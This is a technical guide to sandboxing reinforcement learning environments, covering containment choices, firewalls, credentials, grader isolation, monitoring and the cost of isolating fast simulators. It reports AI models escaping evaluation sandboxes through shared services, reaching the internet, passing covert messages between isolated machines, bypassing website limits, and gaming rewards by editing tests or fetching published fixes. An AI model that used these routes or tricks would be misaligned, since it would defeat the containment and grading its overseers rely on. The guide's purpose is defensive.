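No binding rule appears to require a particular kind of isolation for reinforcement learning environments. AISI's documents are advice. OpenAI (2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the legal requirements it is aligning with, but its August isolation rules are company policy. Other developers also set their own rules. Anthropic, for instance, uses a different containment design for each of its three main agent products because their users differ. Without a law to cite, a reviewer has to record the reasons for the choice.

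### One boundary per tool call, rollout or job

A team also has to decide how much to put inside each boundary. The smallest unit is a single tool call. If a policy uses Python to check one calculation, the environment can start a sandbox, run the code and delete everything. This suits short, separate calculations, but a coding task depends on edited files and installed packages, which the environment would have to save and restore between calls. If each sandbox takes a second to start, 100 tool calls add 100 seconds to the rollout.

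One boundary per rollout, as in *LEGO-RL*, fits coding tasks better because the files last exactly as long as the task. Docker gives each coding agent its own microVM with a separate kernel and a separate copy of Docker Engine, the program that starts containers. The agent can then start containers without access to the host's Docker Engine.

The largest unit is a whole job, such as one virtual machine running 64 containers with one rollout in each. This protects the host from the rollouts but doesn't protect the rollouts from one another. All 64 containers share the guest's kernel, so one kernel crash ends every rollout, and an escape from one container can expose the files and tests of the other 63. If each rollout has a 1-in-10,000 chance of crashing the kernel, a given rollout has about a 0.6% chance of being ended by a crash that one of the other 63 causes.

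Crashes like this can also distort training. If the environment counts a crash as a failure, 63 rollouts may lose reward because of something another rollout did. The team should record which virtual machine each rollout used so that it can drop those 63. Spreading attempts at the same task across machines also helps, because otherwise a program that escapes its container might find another attempt's finished solution and copy it.

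Using a job-sized virtual machine as an outer layer around gVisor sandboxes, as Tencent does, can still be useful. gVisor separates the rollouts from each other, and the cloud provider's hypervisor separates the whole group from other customers. A policy that breaks out of gVisor can reach the other rollouts on that machine, but it must cross the hypervisor or the network to get any further.

### Forwarding code to a separate sandbox

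The program that manages training should be outside the isolation boundary, wherever that boundary goes. Kubernetes' *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Ray and Agent Sandbox* shows one way to do this. A trusted worker process runs the rollout. When the policy writes code, the worker sends it over the network to run in a separate gVisor sandbox, then returns the output to the policy as an observation. The example keeps five sandboxes running so that the worker doesn't have to wait for one to start.

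In the guide's demonstration, the policy first runs a program described as destructive. The sandbox returns an error, the reward is −1 and the worker keeps running. The policy then runs a correct program and receives a reward of 1. The first program only raises a Python exception, which does not threaten the kernel, so the demonstration shows that forwarding works but does not test the isolation.

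AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, uses the same arrangement. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's own code runs in the main process, and only the work it sends to the sandbox runs inside the sandbox. If a developer wrote a calculator tool with `eval`, the policy's code would run in the trusted main process even though the evaluation has a sandbox. Inspect's `local` option runs commands without a separate sandbox. METR blocks it at every isolation level because those commands could access the credentials and files of the program running the evaluation.

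The trusted worker still has to read what the sandbox returns. AISI acknowledges that an agent in a sandbox might try to use this data to attack Inspect's Python code. As with any result from a sandbox, the worker should accept only plain data and limit its size.

*LEGO-RL* instead puts the agent's control program, which builds prompts and chooses how to run tools, inside the sandbox, and the program contacts the model through a proxy outside. This confines more code and lets developers use existing coding agents unchanged. But every sandbox then needs a connection to the proxy, which the policy's code can attack. The proxy should accept only the requests that the agent needs and keep the model's credentials outside the sandbox, as METR does on Hawk.

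### A decision table

Five factors decide most cases.

| Factor | A lighter boundary may be enough | Points to a hardware-isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| What code can run? | Only operations in a restricted language | Any program, through a shell, a compiler or ordinary Python |
| How capable is the policy? | A small model with little skill at security tasks | A frontier model, or any model trained on security tasks |
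| What shares the kernel? | Nothing of value, or rollouts that are cheap to repeat | The trainer, model weights or other people's work |
| What credentials and network access are there? | None | Access to internal services or the internet that the task can't do without |
| What harm would a failure cause? | Lost computing time | Theft of weights or credentials, or damage to outsiders |

The reviewer should consider these factors in order rather than add them up as a score. If the policy can't run native code, there is little reason for a separate kernel. If it can, the reviewer should then remove whatever doesn't need to be on the machine, since moving the trainer elsewhere or deleting an unused credential often reduces the risk with less effort than a stronger boundary. If a capable policy can still run any program on a kernel that serves something valuable, each rollout needs its own virtual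 machine, or gVisor if the possible harm is moderate or virtual machines aren't available.

Credentials and network access need particular care because the policy may be able to use them without breaking any isolation boundary. According to Ray, a sandbox with network access can reach whatever its node can, possibly including the cloud service that issues the node's credentials. A virtual machine with the same network access could have the same problem.

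The table below applies the factors to four invented cases.

| | Small model, disposable machine | Frontier model, shared cluster | Third-party environment | Restricted language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Any Python program | Any program, through a shell | The author's code, and perhaps the policy's | Moves and turns of a simulated robot |
| Policy | Weak | Very capable | Irrelevant to the author's code | Any |
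| Shared kernel | Other rollouts only | Other teams' jobs | The trainer, if installed there | Other simulators |
| Credentials and network | None | A package mirror | None until someone has reviewed the code | None |
| Harm | A few hours of work | Theft, sabotage or an attack on outsiders | Theft of credentials or training data | One failed process |
| Choice | One container per rollout | One microVM per rollout | One virtual machine per environment | Unprivileged process with limits |

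A student trains a small model to write short Python functions. The rollouts run on a rented cloud machine, which the student deletes afterwards, and the trainer runs elsewhere. Each rollout has its own container, which keeps its files separate and limits its memory. The rented machine is normally a virtual machine already, so hardware isolation protects the provider's other customers without any work by the student. Containers would no longer be enough if the student put the trainer on the same machine to save money, or stored a cloud key there to upload results.

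**A frontier model with a shell on a shared cluster** meets all three premises. The policy can compile and run anything, the nodes also run other teams' work, and the policy may be able to find and exploit flaws. Each rollout should run in its own microVM, which should contain neither the trainer nor any credentials. If the cluster can't run virtual machines, the team can use gVisor on nodes reserved for these rollouts, so that at least other teams' work doesn't share a kernel with them. The package mirror needs a separate review because of what happened in July.

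**An environment from a third party** may contain malicious code written by its author, and this risk doesn't depend on the policy's skill. An isolation setting may not help, because it may apply only to the policy's commands. On Hawk, for example, an evaluation's own Python code runs outside the sandbox even at the strict level. METR tells operators to assume that this code can bypass every check in the program that runs it, and uses Kubernetes to enforce the important rules instead.

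A team that hasn't reviewed an environment's package should run the whole environment in a virtual machine and exchange only actions, observations and rewards with it, as plain data. The virtual machine won't stop the package from returning false rewards, so the team also has to check some rewards against its own calculation. Once someone has read the code and pinned its version, the team can run a numeric simulator behind a lighter boundary.

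A program in a restricted language, such as "repeat 4 (forward, turn left)", can't reach the host, so a separate kernel would add little. An unprivileged process with time and memory limits is enough for most policies. A sandbox is a reasonable precaution if the policy is trained to find software flaws and the interpreter is written in a memory-unsafe language. OpenAI wrote its rule about software that processes model output with such risks in mind.

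### When to use a dedicated host

A dedicated host removes the neighbours that a virtual machine still has, which is worth the expense in a few situations.

A hardware-isolated machine is required when a task teaches or tests attacks on kernels and virtual machines. AISI, for example, runs some evaluations that test whether an agent can escape its sandbox. If completing the task means defeating the boundary, a team should plan for the agent to succeed and keep nothing valuable where it could reach it after escaping. The same applies to a policy that has already shown it can escape from the virtual machines in use.

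GPU tasks can also need dedicated hardware. None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can use a GPU, so an operator who allows GPUs at the strict level gets an ordinary container that runs on the node's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends either dedicated infrastructure or extra precautions, such as cutting off the internet and having people approve actions. A team that can give a virtual machine its own GPU has less need for dedicated hardware.

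A dedicated host also makes sense when the sandboxes would otherwise share a machine with a workload whose secrets would be disastrous to leak, such as the weights of an unreleased model. Timing attacks between virtual machines are difficult, but moving the sandboxes to another machine removes the shared processor that these attacks depend on.

Most teams can't afford a separate physical machine for every rollout, but they can reserve one host for a group of risky rollouts and give each rollout its own virtual machine. The host needs a network connection at least as restricted as the sandboxes'. Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted by The Stack, says that high-security tests commonly use a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A diode would suit an escape test that only has to send out results, but not ordinary training, where the policy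 has to send in a command and read the output at every step.

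## Closing and testing the routes a virtual machine leaves open

A virtual machine gives the policy's code its own kernel, but the code can still cause harm through the network, services that several sandboxes share, stolen credentials, shared hardware and the reward. A team has to close each route separately and then test that it stays closed.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an evaluation environment through a supporting service, not a flaw in the virtual machine (The Stack). In September, a network misconfiguration gave an OpenAI model limited internet access during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). OpenAI (2026) describes a supposedly offline test at the security company Irregular that had internet access because of a configuration error. Evaluators at AISI had turned on internet access deliberately but hadn't told the agents how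 they could use it, and some agents acted outside the test.

A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented any of these incidents, because each began with a connection that the network allowed.

### Network access

The safest sandbox has no network connection. The trusted worker can still send commands and read output through a channel the host controls, so a coding task that already has all its files loses very little.

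If a task does need the network, the firewall should deny all outgoing traffic by default, for every protocol and not just web traffic, and allow only listed destinations. This is safer than listing forbidden destinations, because an entry forgotten from that list leaves a route open while everything appears to work. If someone forgets to list an allowed destination, a task breaks and somebody notices.

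The firewall also has to run on the host or on separate equipment, where code with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can't change its rules. Kata's virtual machines don't filter network traffic, so Red Hat (2026) suggests combining them with OpenShell, a tool that controls what an AI agent can send. However, a companion post from Red Hat (2026) warns that OpenShell's proxy shares the agent's kernel, so an attack on that kernel could also corrupt the proxy.

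A task may need the network only while the environment is preparing it. *LEGO-RL* has separate network rules for each phase of a rollout, so a team can allow downloads during preparation and close the connection before the policy's first command.

### Offline copies of packages and web pages

Most coding tasks use the network to install software, which a team can do in advance. For each task, the team can run the known solution once, record which packages it installs, and build them into the task's image. If the policy tries to install another package, it gets a "package not found" error as an ordinary observation.

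This also saves time. In *LEGO-RL*, the median sandbox took 1.04 seconds to set up from a prebuilt image, compared with 36.2 seconds when the system built the software for each rollout. Mounting the agent's software read-only, instead of installing it every time, cut that step from 7.82 seconds to 0.51. Packing the test software into the image made grading about a second slower, but the developers kept it so that rewards wouldn't depend on whether an outside server was working.

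Unlike an offline copy, a caching proxy fetches whatever it doesn't already have, so it needs its own internet connection, and anyone who takes over the proxy gets that connection too. Jason Keirstead, the security executive who recommended data diodes, told The Stack that sandboxes don't need such a proxy. He would have agents request packages from human operators or other agents, who would then put the packages in a read-only location. This would rarely delay training, since the team knows the tasks beforehand.

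Web pages are harder to replace. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that OpenAI saves and indexes large numbers of real pages for the policy to search and browse, and that test environments such as WebArena had already done something similar. Saved pages are enough for finding information, but they can't process an order or remember a login, so tasks that involve those actions need an imitation website that runs on the team's own machines.

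### Shared services and credentials

Separate sandboxes can communicate if they can all write to the same service. During the events that led to the July attack, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact with one another, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. One shared service that accepts writes from 1,200 sandboxes connects

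1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

pairs of them. To prevent this, a team can make a shared service read-only for the sandboxes or give each rollout its own copy of the service.

Shared services are easy to miss because people often add them to save resources. *LEGO-RL* uses a background program that delivers parts of a software image when a sandbox first reads them. By default, each image gets its own copy, but the copies kept accumulating, so the developers switched to one shared copy. They acknowledge that this gave up some isolation. The change may have been reasonable, but a reviewer should know about it.

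OpenAI has designed its new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A reviewer can check this by listing every service the sandbox can reach, then everything each of those services can reach, and so on until the list stops growing. If the sandbox can reach the internet through a single service, one flaw in that service is enough to give it internet access. For a package store, the fix is to cut the store off from the internet and have another machine, which the sandboxes can't contact, copy packages into it.

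The same review should cover credentials. A standing credential stays valid after the rollout ends, so a thief can keep using it. The best design keeps all credentials out of the sandbox. If a rollout has to upload a file, the trusted worker can collect and upload it. If the sandbox must upload the file itself, the team can issue a token that allows one upload and expires after 20 minutes. People also leave keys in software images, configuration files and old versions of a project, so the team should scan each image before using it. The firewall should block access to the cloud service that issues credentials to the node.

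### Shared hardware and single-use machines

The covert channels that Lampson described in 1973 also exist between virtual machines on the same host. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate virtual machines passed messages through shared hardware, though most of the channels were slow and difficult to use. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) points out that most of these tests told the agents which channel to use or how to encode the messages, so they show what the agents can do with help rather than what they would do unprompted.

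The danger of a slow channel depends on the size of the secret it could leak. At one bit a second, copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years, but copying a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. The low speed protects the weights but not credentials, which is another reason to keep credentials off hosts that run untrusted code. Spreading attempts at the same task across hosts also helps.

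Destroying each virtual machine after its rollout keeps altered tools, leftover files and background programs from reaching the next rollout. This adds little time to long rollouts. Over 3,699 rollouts in *LEGO-RL*, preparing the sandbox took an average of 21.6 seconds out of 920, or 2.3% of the time. The slowest 1% of preparations took more than 275 seconds.

### Keeping the grader out of the policy's reach

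The reward has to leave the sandbox for training to work, so no firewall can close this route. *LEGO-RL* lists six ways its rewards went wrong during development and what its developers did about each.

| Problem | Share affected before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reads the project's version history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one entry while the policy works, and restore it for grading |
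| The policy downloads the published fix | 1.9% | Separate network rules for each phase, enforced by a helper that the policy can't change |
| The policy edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to test files |
| The grader applies the correct solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks and watch for suspicious rewards during training |
| The grader needs the network | Not measured | Put everything the tests need into the task's image |
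| The project is only partly built | Not measured | Stop at the first build error and report a failed setup instead of a reward of 0 |

The policy causes the first three problems, and the other three are faults in the environment. The fourth is worse than it looks. If the grader applies the correct solution itself, a policy that does nothing will pass. Usually all eight attempts at the task then pass, and training learns nothing from it. But suppose one attempt edits the same lines as the correct solution, so that the grader can't apply it and the tests fail. That attempt gets an advantage of

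−√(7 × 7 / (8 × 1)) ≈ −2.47

under GRPO, and training pushes the policy away from doing the work.

*LEGO-RL*, like *Rufus-Air*, grades each rollout in the sandbox where the policy worked, so undoing edits to the test files still leaves any altered test runner in place. A stronger design uses a second single-use machine for grading:

1. Stop every program in the policy's sandbox.
2. Copy out the policy's changes to the project as plain text, leaving out any changes to test files.
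3. Start a clean machine from the task's original image and apply the changes.
4. Add the tests, run them, and return only the result.
5. Destroy both machines.

At *LEGO-RL*'s median times, the second machine would add about 7.7 seconds to a rollout of 770 seconds, or 1%.

The policy's program still runs beside the tests on the second machine and could interfere with them. If the task only requires the program to turn an input into an output, the grader can keep the expected outputs on another machine and compare the results there. This is harder for tests that load the policy's code into their own process. *LEGO-RL* reports that its defences address the observed failures but may not withstand every strategy, so a team should also read a sample of the rollouts that earned full reward.

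### Offline training and the links that remain

Two developers cut off live internet access in October 2026. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic did so on October 9 for all its internal evaluations, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for its frontier models. All reinforcement learning of those models now uses saved pages. The models' code runs in restricted containers inside lightweight virtual machines, and firewalls and access controls protect the physical servers. Constantin reports that OpenAI will keep training offline until it has better safeguards.

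Critics had been asking for stricter separation since July. ZURB quotes Heather Ceylan, head of information security at Box, who wants developers to know and close every route out of their networks. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network, but expects that companies won't pay for them "until they're forced to." iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in containers, argues that limited network access doesn't stay limited for long.

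OpenAI replies that full isolation isn't feasible yet, because training runs need some outside services to operate and to let staff monitor them. The remaining links carry measurements, logs and authentication. But OpenAI's own tests of these services give the critics good evidence. The company found flaws or configuration errors in almost all of them that could give limited internet access, according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026).

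Cutting the links entirely would prevent anyone from watching a run from outside, but the links don't have to connect directly to the sandbox. A collector on the host can read the sandbox's output and pass it on, so the policy's code has no address to call. Like the trusted worker, the collector should accept only plain data, and it should have no internet access of its own. A team training small models on coding tasks has less reason to keep any outside link, since it can store logs on a local disk and copy them later.

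### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can reveal a route that the team failed to close. OpenAI runs small detectors on the model's internal activity for every token. When a detector flags something worrying, automated investigators that use more compute examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies considerably between workloads.

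OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. A response could therefore take an hour, while the average rollout in *LEGO-RL* lasts about 15 minutes. Since November, OpenAI's system has automatically stopped a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI announced these measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

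False alarms limit how much people can check. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 10,000, a team that runs a million rollouts a day gets 100 false alarms. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours a day, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts.

Firewall logs require far fewer resources, and they are more useful when the firewall is strict. If a sandbox has no permitted destinations, any attempt to connect is worth recording. Ordinary software also tries to connect, for example to check for updates, so the team should first run the known solutions and note which attempts are routine.

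### A test procedure

Before testing, the team writes down which connections each kind of sandbox should have. The tests then compare the real network with that list.

**Tests should confirm that forbidden connections fail and permitted ones work.** They should run inside a sandbox with the same image, account and network rules that the policy will have, and try to reach the internet, another sandbox, the host, the trainer, internal services and the cloud service that issues credentials. They should also try the permitted connections, because a broken test program will report that every connection fails. These tests would probably have caught the error at Irregular before the evaluation began.

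**The tests need repeating after every change** to the network, the images or the supporting services, and after any change that calls for reclassifying the environment. Ideally, a short version also runs whenever a host starts. If one host in 1,000 has the wrong rules, testing ten hosts at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, but at a million rollouts a day, about 1,000 of them will run on that host.

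**Tests should assume that one layer has already failed.** The tester doesn't need an exploit, because the team can grant the rights that a successful attacker would have.

| Suppose the policy controls | It should still be unable to |
|---|---|
| The whole virtual machine, as administrator | Change the network rules, reach another sandbox or read the tests |
| The package store | Reach the internet or alter the packages that other rollouts use |
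| The host | Read the model's weights, use standing credentials or control other hosts |
| The grading machine | Change the reward of any other rollout |

If a row fails, the design depends on a single layer at that point. The second row is often the hardest to satisfy because whoever controls a shared store can usually change what is in it. Signed packages help if each sandbox checks the signatures and the signing key is kept elsewhere.

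**The team should check that alerts reach someone who will act.** It can make a harmless forbidden connection from a test sandbox, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to identify the rollout and respond. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that an internal OpenAI team saw an early sign of the July events in late May but did nothing about it. Even a timely alert needs someone responsible for it. AISI did better with its own incident. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

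Operators should test **the stop command** on a full-sized job. Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop background programs that the policy has already started, so the test should measure the time until the last virtual machine has shut down and the last connection has closed. The command also has to work when the training program has crashed or the ordinary network is down.

The team should keep the test results with the environment's record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and dated test results are among the easiest evidence to include.

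### OpenAI's test of its own boundary

The largest published test of this kind is OpenAI's test of its new training environment. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attacked the environment using hundreds of billions of tokens. Their goals were to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between isolated tasks. 程 reports that OpenAI also gave them the source code, configuration and documentation of its infrastructure.

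Agents escaped some of the virtual machines by combining several flaws, and in some cases ran code on the host. OpenAI sent fixes to Kata Containers, gVisor, the Linux kernel and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. It also added monitoring for the hidden channels between machines. According to Constantin, the company concluded that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but that future models would probably find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

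The test was demanding because the agents had better information than a policy in training normally would. Giving an attacker advantages is useful in a test because it exposes flaws sooner, though some readers complained that OpenAI had handed the agents all the tools they needed. The conclusion that there was "no easy way out" is harder to assess, because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the results, and the phrase does not rule out difficult escapes.

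Both gVisor and Kata received fixes, so the test doesn't settle which kind of boundary is stronger. It strengthens the case for keeping credentials and internet routes off the host, because a virtual machine can fail even at a company that has spent heavily on it. Other teams can benefit from the fixes without running a test of that size, but only after they install the updated versions. They can also use the method on a small scale by building a disposable replica with no outside connection, giving a capable agent its configuration, and asking the agent to look for mistakes.

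## What it costs to isolate a simple simulator too strongly

Putting a simple numeric simulator behind the same boundary as a coding task would add some protection against undiscovered flaws. But training could take many times longer, because sending an action across the boundary and getting the result back takes far longer than the simulator needs to run a step.

### The slowdown formula

Let t be the time one step takes and c the crossing cost, the time that the boundary adds to each exchange of an action for a result. If the policy waits for every result, isolation multiplies the simulation time by

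(t + c) / t = 1 + c/t.

A billion steps at 10 microseconds each take about 2.8 hours. If crossing the isolation boundary adds 500 microseconds to each step, the same billion steps take about 5.9 days, 51 times as long.

Developers also repeat training many times to find good settings. According to PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, the reinforcement learning library's developers used to run about 200 experiments for each environment. Done one after another, 200 runs take 23 days at 2.8 hours each and more than three years at 5.9 days each.

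Sending many actions at once reduces the slowdown. If n environments sit behind the same boundary and share each crossing, it falls to

1 + c/(nt).

With a batch of 1,000 environments, the slowdown is a factor of 1.05 if one processor core steps them all in turn, because the steps take 10 milliseconds and crossing the isolation boundary adds 0.5. If 50 cores share the work, the steps take only 0.2 milliseconds but the crossing still takes 0.5, so the slowdown rises to 3.5. A faster simulator therefore needs larger batches to keep the slowdown small. Batching doesn't help if every environment has its own machine, because each action then needs its own crossing.

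These delays add little to the running time of coding tasks. In a ten-minute rollout, one second of start-up adds less than 0.2%. *Orchard* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for coding agents, reports an average of 0.28 seconds to execute a command. A hundred such commands take 28 seconds, under 5% of the rollout, and some of that time is spent running the commands themselves. But the same delay on every step of Cart Pole would make a billion steps take almost nine years.

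The relative overhead of isolation also depends on how long the policy takes to choose an action. If a language model needs two seconds to choose a move in a board game, 500 microseconds of isolation overhead adds 0.025% to that time. Strong isolation slows a run significantly only when the policy and the simulator are both fast.

### Is 500 microseconds realistic?

Even when the trainer and the environment are ordinary processes on one machine, the trainer has to pack each action into bytes and make a system call. The kernel then copies the bytes and wakes the environment's process, which unpacks them. The result returns the same way. A virtual machine adds a virtual network card or similar device to this path, and a separate host adds a real network.

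Benchmarks of ordinary processes give a rough idea of how much isolation slows a simple simulator. In *PufferLib*, Suárez (2024) measured Cart Pole at 270,000 steps a second on one core of a 24-core desktop, or 3.7 microseconds a step. With Gymnasium's multiprocessing, which gives each environment its own process, the whole desktop ran only 82,000 steps a second. If the test ran 24 environments, one per core, each round of 24 steps took about 290 microseconds, nearly all of it overhead. The same calculation for a six-core laptop gives about 430 microseconds. Suárez also found that Gymnasium's multiprocessing and a similar method in another popular library scaled badly above about 1,000 synchronizations per second per core.

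Better engineering makes crossings much faster. PufferLib's own multiprocessing reached 460,000 steps a second on the same desktop, and 3 million when the trainer didn't have to wait for the slowest environments. The processes exchange data through shared memory and continually check a shared flag instead of waiting for the kernel to wake them. Strong isolation removes this sharing, so a team can't count on the same speed across a virtual machine boundary.

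Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, measured simulator speed on a drone-hovering task. On one workstation, the simulator peaked at 78,600 steps a second in a single process, 23,800 when split among several processes, and 2,600 when actions travelled through ROS 2, software that passes messages between the parts of a robot. With a single environment, ROS 2 added roughly 190 microseconds per step on the workstation, with a wide margin of error, but on a laptop the ROS 2 version was faster than the direct one.

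Given these results, 500 microseconds is a plausible assumption for the time per crossing, but the actual time varies between setups. A team can measure its own by sending 10,000 actions to an environment that immediately returns a fixed result.

### How fast simulators run

Running slower environments in separate processes can save time because they run in parallel. Towers and colleagues compared running environments in sequence with giving each its own process. For Cart Pole, separate processes were slower, and a version that updated all the carts with array arithmetic was faster than both. For Lunar Lander, a more complex simulation of a spacecraft, separate processes were faster on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory but slower on Google's Colab service.

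The effect on training depends on how much of the total time goes on simulation. Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *EnvPool*, profiled a policy learning the Atari game Breakout in eight environments at a time, and found that stepping the environments was the main bottleneck. Replacing a Python loop with their C++ engine cut training from 200 minutes to about 73, so stepping must have taken at least 127 of the original 200 minutes, or 64%. If the simulator takes a fraction f of the training time and isolation slows it by a factor S, the whole run takes

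1 + f(S − 1)

times as long. With f at 0.64 and S at 51, that is 33 times.

Adding cores doesn't necessarily make up for the overhead of isolation. On a machine with 256 cores, Weng and colleagues got 72,000 Atari frames a second from separate Python processes, only about 15 times as many as from a simple loop on one core. Their own engine produced 1.07 million frames a second.

Simulators have become much faster since then. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes 12 environments written in C that each run at more than a million steps a second on one core. Training is slower because the policy also has to choose actions and learn. PufferLib 3.0 trained at up to 4 million steps a second on one GPU, and a 2026 post reprinted by Backlist reports up to 20 million for newer versions. Version 5.0 dropped its Python environments, which PufferAI says were more than 100 times slower.

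Suarez's longest reported run covered 640 billion steps of a multiplayer game in 3 days and 8 hours on six GPUs. If each step required a separate 500-microsecond crossing of the isolation boundary, the crossings would add about ten years of waiting, which the team would have to spread over many machines.

Some numeric simulators are slow enough that isolation adds little to their running time. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) reports about 260 steps a second for a simulated air battle between two aircraft. With ten aircraft on each side, the Python version runs at about 8 steps a second, so a crossing of the isolation boundary would add only 0.4% to the time for a step.

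The table applies the formula to five environments, each with one 500-microsecond crossing per step.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air battle, one against one, C++ (Sun and Tan) | 260 | 3.8 ms | 1.13 |
| Atari Breakout (Suárez) | 1,200 | 830 µs | 1.6 |
| Bigfish, a simple arcade game (Suárez) | 25,000 | 40 µs | 13.5 |
| Cart Pole in Python (Suárez) | 270,000 | 3.7 µs | 136 |
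| A PufferLib environment in C (Suarez) | 1,000,000 | 1 µs | 501 |

### Simulators that run on a GPU

A GPU performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. A simulator built for GPUs therefore keeps the same kind of data for all its robots, such as their joint angles, in a single array with one row per robot, and updates every row together. The policy runs on the same GPU, where it reads the array of observations and writes an array of actions, so the data never has to leave the GPU's memory.

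In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used this design to train a four-legged robot on a single GPU. Thousands of copies of the robot walked in one simulation, and training took less than four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for rough terrain. All the robots shared one large map tiled with slopes, stairs and obstacles. When a robot mastered its tile, the program moved it to a harder one.

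Giving each robot its own virtual machine would undo this design. A virtual machine normally takes a whole GPU, so 4,000 robots would need 4,000 GPUs, each almost idle. Some GPUs can be divided into isolated parts, but only into a handful. Each machine would also need its own copy of the map, and the trainer would have to collect observations from 4,000 machines at every step. Rudin and colleagues note that even within a single computer, moving data between the CPU and the GPU can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own computation.

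*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) compared PufferLib's C version of the game Pong with a version that runs on the GPU, using one GPU machine. With random actions, the GPU version ran 275 million steps a second, 4.6 times as fast as the C version. When the same kind of policy was learning, the GPU version ran 35.5 million steps a second and the C version ran 854,000, a 42-fold difference. The C version could already simulate 70 times as fast as it trained, so most of the gain in training speed must have come from the rest of the training loop, which includes moving data.

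Memory layout can slow training even without an isolation boundary. According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0*, an earlier driving simulator trained at only about 50,000 steps a second, mainly because of how it arranged and batched data in memory. Vinitsky (2025) reports that its successor trains at 300,000 steps a second on one GPU.

More demanding simulations run more slowly. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) gives training speeds of 38,000 to 487,000 steps a second for robot-arm and hand tasks on one GPU. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, runs 8,192 copies of Cart Pole at about 2 million steps a second in total, but a task of pushing a soft object reaches only 8,860 steps a second. Advancing all 8,192 Cart Pole copies by one step takes about 4 milliseconds, so a single 500-microsecond crossing shared by all the copies would add 12% to each step.

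You can't tell much about the boundary a simulator needs from its subject. *NASimJax* (2026) trains policies to attack computer networks, but it simulates the network on the GPU and attacks no real computer, so its subject is no reason to use a virtual machine. The simulator reaches 4 million steps a second, with 4,096 environments in 16 gigabytes of memory, or about 4 megabytes each.

### Serving simple games from containers

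OpenEnv, a framework for sharing environments, puts even simple games behind a network connection. According to *Field Report*, each environment is a small web server in a Docker container, and the trainer sends it requests to reset or take a step. In the Connect Four example in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the action is just a column number.

This suits language models, which take so long to choose a move that a millisecond's delay hardly matters. It would suit a small network much less, because at one millisecond per request, a billion moves would take 11.6 days if the policy waited for each one. Running 128 games in parallel could in theory cut this to about two hours, but the server would then have to answer 128,000 requests a second, far more than a typical Python web server can handle.

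OpenEnv can avoid using a separate container for every game. According to Hugging Face's *Scaling OpenEnv*, its plain HTTP interface needs a new container for each session, but many sessions can share a container if they use WebSockets, which are connections that stay open.

The container also adds code that an attacker could target. A game running inside the training process receives the column number directly, but in OpenEnv the number first passes through a web server and a parser. The container limits the damage from a flaw in either, but neither would be needed without the network connection.

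### Memory, resets and debugging

The four numbers that describe a Cart Pole take up 16 bytes, so the states of 8,192 copies fit in about 131 kilobytes. If each copy ran in its own virtual machine with 128 megabytes of memory, the virtual machines would need about a terabyte.

Starting a fresh machine for every rollout also slows resets. At 10 microseconds a step, a 500-step rollout of Cart Pole takes 5 milliseconds, while even a fast microVM takes around 150 milliseconds to start. The ratio is far larger early in training, when the pole falls after a few dozen steps. Cart Pole gains nothing from the fresh machine, because a reset only has to replace the four numbers that make up its state.

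Boundaries can also make errors harder to reproduce. Haridevan and colleagues repeated the same drone flight 100 times. The single-process version followed practically the same path every time, while the ROS 2 version drifted because messages arrived after varying delays. Sometimes the simulation advanced several steps before an action reached it, so the policy was reacting to an outdated observation. In the single-process version, five training runs with the same random seed produced identical policies, which makes it much easier to tell whether a code change caused a difference. The delays came from asynchronous messaging, so a boundary that waits for each reply could avoid them, but the trainer would then have to wait for the full crossing time on each exchange.

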